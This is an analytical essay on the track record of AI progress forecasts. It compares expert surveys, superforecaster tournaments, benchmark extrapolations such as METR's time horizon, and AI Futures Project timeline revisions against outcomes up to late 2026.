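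There is less evidence than one might expect that the combination beats a base rate alone. Kokotajlo argues indirectly that it does. Half the tournament's volunteers were trained in reference-class forecasting, so presumably at least one relied on it heavily. The project's combined forecasts did at least as well as its best individual forecasters, so using the outside view as much as possible probably wouldn't have beaten the combined forecasts, though it might have come close. This argument relies on a guess about what an unidentified volunteer did, and the combined forecasts also benefited from averaging many people's errors.

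Other results suggest that adjustments can make forecasts worse. The political experts in Tetlock's earlier tournament and the energy experts in Meng and colleagues' study did worse than the trend alone, though they could have started from it and improved on it. They may never have started from the trend, or they may have started from it and adjusted badly.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 30 percent of some kind of event happens, but half of the cases really have a 10 percent chance and the other half a 50 percent chance:

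| Forecast for the less likely cases | Forecast for the more likely cases | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (base rate only) | 30% (base rate only) | 0.42 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.34 |
| 0% | 90% | 0.51 |

A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of cases apart gains a lot by adjusting the right amount, but one who adjusts too much does worse than someone who never looked at the cases. A tournament could test which is more common by recording each forecaster's base rate before the final forecast and scoring both numbers.

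Kokotajlo recommends using the outside view far more than comes naturally, even for questions about advanced AI. He points out that people who did well on some kinds of geopolitical question tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill. But the skill may not extend to AI, where Todd found superforecasters less accurate than AI experts. It also may not extend to distant dates, because geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty.

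## How both kinds of answer have fared on AI

HLMI and full automation of labor had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet score the dates that experts gave for them or the dates that others computed from past progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. But experts have also forecast many smaller events that now have outcomes, and we can compare the pace implied by past-progress answers with what has happened since.

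### Milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys

The ESPAI also asks when AI will reach 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median forecasts with what AI had achieved by 2023. The 2016 forecasts did very well. By his count, six milestones came earlier than experts expected and six later, though his table seems to show at least seven late ones. AI missed only one milestone that the experts had been 90 percent sure it would reach by then, which was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

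The 2022 forecasts, from a similar group answering the same questions, did much worse:

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
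| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

In Alexander's 2023 check of the 2022 forecasts, AI had reached nine milestones, all before their median dates. But no median in the 2022 forecasts was earlier than 2024, so he could find forecasts that were too late but not ones that were too early. The dates by which the experts gave each milestone a 10 percent chance are better evidence. If these had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early, and eight did. Some of the grading is a matter of opinion, and Alexander counts human-level speech transcription as achieved in one of his tables but not in the other.

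Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the survey went out. A program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the experts predicted 2027. This error can't have come from misjudging the pace of future progress, because none was needed. Alexander wondered whether people had assumed that a survey would only ask about unsolved problems. So he looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, and found that the experts had expected them to take between 4 and 10 years.

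He suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds right, such as "about six years" for something hard but not impossible. If the event happens in 2023, someone who gave that answer in both 2016 and 2022 will have been off by about one year the first time and about five the second. The predicted dates did slide in this way, with the typical milestone moving three years later over the six years between the surveys.

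The 2022 experts were also poor at predicting the order of the milestones. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, so moving every date earlier by the same amount would leave most of the error.

The largest miss since then is in mathematics. In 2022 the experts moved their date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier, to 2037, which was still about 11 years too late. In the December 2024 round, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI solved one of those in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

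### Forecasts for a fixed date

A forecast for a fixed date is a fairer test because the result can turn out either higher or lower than expected. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks to humanity, which included questions about scores on standard AI tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The two groups gave these chances to the results that occurred:

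| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY | 44% | 20% |

Giving a 44 percent chance to something that then happens is not in itself a mistake. The three results also weren't independent, since a better language model tends to do better on all three tests, and one unexpected advance could explain everything in the table. Had they been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied about a 2 percent chance of all three happening, and the superforecasters' about 0.1 percent.

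The tournament also covered subjects other than AI, and experts and superforecasters were equally accurate over the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, so their low forecasts for AI didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has made similar errors since. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader of its post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. The progress the panel expected over five years therefore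 amounted to only a few problems, and a larger test would better measure the panel's error.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI model should complete four times out of five. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

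The experts' forecast for the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. But they didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 3.4 to 8 hours in about nine months, so they must have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. They seem to have relied on the past trend for the forecast a few months ahead, but on something else for the later one.

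The panel's longer forecast is similar. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers only non-physical work and is easier to meet than HLMI. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and even odds around 2057. No one can score this forecast yet. The misses on near-term questions are only weak evidence that it is too late, because someone can underestimate programming scores and still be right about how long the rest of office work will take.

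### The survey for 2025

A group that expected much faster progress did better. AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When people forecast | Forecast | Result |
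|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
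| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench score, partly because scores on such tests often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. The Cybench forecast was too low, which Epoch AI attributes partly to people who described how hard the test was instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. This is weak evidence for using past results when they exist.

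Revenue forecasts show the limits of that advice. Extrapolation was a reasonable method, and many respondents used it, assuming revenue would double or triple each year. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling a better figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion. That is still far below the result, because the growth rate changed and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

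People who expected HLMI by 2030 made higher forecasts for the tests than people who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. So we couldn't use a year's results, even on seven measures, to judge whose HLMI date to believe. Epoch AI notes that someone may expect HLMI late because they doubt that high scores matter much, rather than because they expect low scores.

### Other scores for direct forecasts

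Todd's comparison of several groups adds a few cases from outside this survey. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Forecasters mostly expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. But most had also correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

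Todd's forecasts as a LEAP panelist were higher than most but still too low on tests. He predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He says he was too low because he often placed his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He also thought about scores in percentage points. With the steady growth he describes, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks. Simple extrapolation has the same problem.

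Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The site's combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts an event from how often it has happened before, by 1.25 points over all questions but only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Judgment therefore still helped on AI, though less than usual. The AI questions may have been harder, and Laplace's rule is one of the crudest ways to use a record of past events.

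### Hanson's subfields in 2026

Past-progress answers contain no near-term forecasts, but simple extrapolation gives the distance that a field should have covered by any year. For three of the respondents in AI Impacts' list of Hanson's results, this gives:

| Subfield and answer | Date of human-level ability | Distance covered by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 20% (2013) | 2093 | 33% |
| Analogical reasoning, 5% (2012) | 2392 | 8.5% |
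| Robotic grasping, under 1% (2014) | After 3990 | Under 1.6% |

For language, an estimate of a third of the way looks much too low. By 2023, AI could write a good high school history essay and answer factual questions better than an expert, according to Alexander's grading. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the MMLU test as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering subjects from chemistry to law, the top score rose from 13.4 percent in early 2025 to 44.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1.

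But tests like these cover only part of language. They mostly have short questions with known answers, and they measure knowledge as much as language use. A person who speaks perfectly well would fail Humanity's Last Exam, so a score of 44.7 percent doesn't mean a model is 44.7 percent of the way to human-level language. Alexander did not count translation at the level of a fluent amateur, or telephone banking, as achieved by 2023. More recently, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

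Even someone who gives these gaps a lot of weight would struggle to defend 33 percent. If the true figure were 80 percent, the language field would have covered 60 points in the 13 years since Cardie's answer, after 20 points in the previous 20 years. A pace that doubled every seven years throughout would produce both numbers. Cardie could therefore have been right about the past, and the date of 2093 wrong only because simple extrapolation assumed a constant pace.

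No test measures analogical reasoning as well as MMLU and its successors measure language. Mathematical research probably depends on analogy, since mathematicians often solve a problem by seeing that it resembles one from another area, and AI has now solved hundreds of open problems. That is hard to reconcile with the subfield having covered less than a tenth of the distance. However, a model might find proofs by other means, such as trying far more approaches than a person could. Melanie Mitchell may also have been thinking of everyday analogies, which mathematics results hardly test. The results are evidence that 2392 is too late, but they don't measure how far the subfield has come.

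For robotic grasping, the past-progress answer looks better, at least up to 2023. The 2016 survey's direct forecast was that robots would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but they couldn't when Alexander checked. The experts also expected robots to be able to assemble any Lego set by 2026, and they couldn't do that yet either. Aaron Dollar, who gave the past-progress answer, was plainly right that his field had further to go than language did. It is unclear whether it needs two thousand years, because Dollar also said that progress was speeding up, and an answer of "under 1 percent" sets no upper limit on the date.

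These three answers suggest that experts asked about past progress knew something about which subfields were hard. They ranked language first, analogical reasoning second and grasping last, and the little evidence available supports at least the first and last places. The dates computed from their answers were much less accurate than the ranking.

### Extrapolating what someone has measured

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to replace a remembered fraction with a measured series. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI model try the same tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 percent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three different doubling times, depending on how far back the trend begins. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late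 November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Starting from there, the three trends give quite different forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | About 20 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | About 40 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 110 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes choosing between them. In January her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly more than the long-run trend implied, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. That would be above even the fastest of the three trends, although the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours.

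METR's original tasks can't settle which trend was right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and every forecast in the table is above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of these. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

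The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, that shift would move a forecast date by about five months, which is small compared with the decades at stake in Hanson's method.

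Measured time is also an imperfect unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy stretch around 2024, which may explain some of the fast growth since then. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon also grew quickly on the harder stretch, from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every four months.

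### Forecasters who follow the trends

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress mainly by extrapolating such series. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described full automation of coding in early 2027, followed by superintelligence within the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would delay those events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75 percent as more data came in.

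Their forecasts for 2026 onward moved the other way. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

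In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give two reasons for the April change. The first is faster growth in METR's time horizon. The second is the quality of Claude Opus 4.6, which persuaded Kokotajlo that an Automated Coder needs a shorter horizon than he had thought. This second reason rests on a judgment about the threshold, which cannot be derived from a data series.

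By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a method whose end point is easier to estimate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they start with how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtract 1 so that "no help" counts as zero, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

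Much of that calculation depends on the first number, and some of the evidence for it comes from people at AI companies. Staff at Anthropic estimated on average that AI made them 4 times faster, while a METR study had measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. The same formula gives an Automated Coder in about September 2027 if the first number is 4, and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04. The forecast therefore rests partly on asking experts about their recent experience, as Hanson did, but over months instead of decades.

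In November the group revised its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Only half a year earlier, the LEAP experts had put a similar event in the 2050s.

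If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this could be luck. It could also mean that the forecasters kept responding too weakly to new evidence. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should adjust the forecast now.

### When the trend itself changes

An abrupt change in November's data shows how an extrapolation can fail. OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models since 2022 predicted the company's own code after pretraining alone, scored by log-perplexity, where lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. A forecast that extended the first line would have been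 wrong almost immediately, even though the line was based on four years of precise measurements.

It isn't clear how long the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up this stage of training, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, not a certainty. If it is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the rate over the last nine months.

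The choice of series matters too. Anthropic's chief scientist explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that predicting text doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Indexes that combine many tests of finished models show no such break in 2026. METR's hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could account for the mismatch. A forecaster who used an index of test scores in January would have been roughly right by November, while one who used the text measure would have been badly wrong.

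### Why most of the errors were too slow

Most checked forecasts of AI capabilities underestimated the pace of progress. The planning fallacy is the opposite error, but most of these forecasters were predicting other people's work. In Todd's comparison, the heads of AI companies, who were predicting their own companies' work, expected slightly too much progress.

Some of the pattern arises because only some forecasts can be checked so far. A forecast made in 2024 that something will happen in 2054 can be shown to be too late at any time before then, as the one about mathematics was, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2054. The same is true of nearly every long-range forecast about AI. Forecasts for a fixed date don't have this bias, yet they also tend to underestimate progress, though by less. In the survey for 2025, three of the five test forecasts were within about 10 percent of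 the result, and the other two were too low.

The choice of tests may also contribute. Researchers usually design a test around things that models can't do yet but might soon, and companies then train models to do well on it. Tests also favor tasks that a computer can mark, where training works best. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated 80 percent time horizons with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

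Naam's comparison shows the limits of what a time horizon measures more than it shows a failed forecast, since METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. It also shows that a forecaster can underestimate AI's progress on tests while overestimating its progress at real work. Forecasters have underestimated revenue too. Customers paid about twice as much for AI in 2025 as a group of unusually bullish forecasters had expected. The selection of tests can't explain that error, because training a model for a test wouldn't bring in that revenue.

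Acceleration explains more of why forecasters underestimated progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The report attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters who expected the old pace to continue would then have predicted too little progress through no fault in their reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that this may have been a one-time speedup rather than continuing acceleration. On Epoch AI's combined index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each was fairly steady before and after. If so, a forecaster who now expects progress to keep speeding up could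 predict too much.

Acceleration doesn't explain why experts placed a 2019 poker result in 2027, or why a panel expected growth in time horizons to slow after 2026, because both forecasts went against a record that was already public. The longest of these checks covers only the ten years from the 2016 survey to 2026. The forecasts that were most clearly too late concern mathematics, programming and language. But the date of HLMI depends on the last tasks AI learns to do, and the 2016 experts' forecast for folding laundry was too early.
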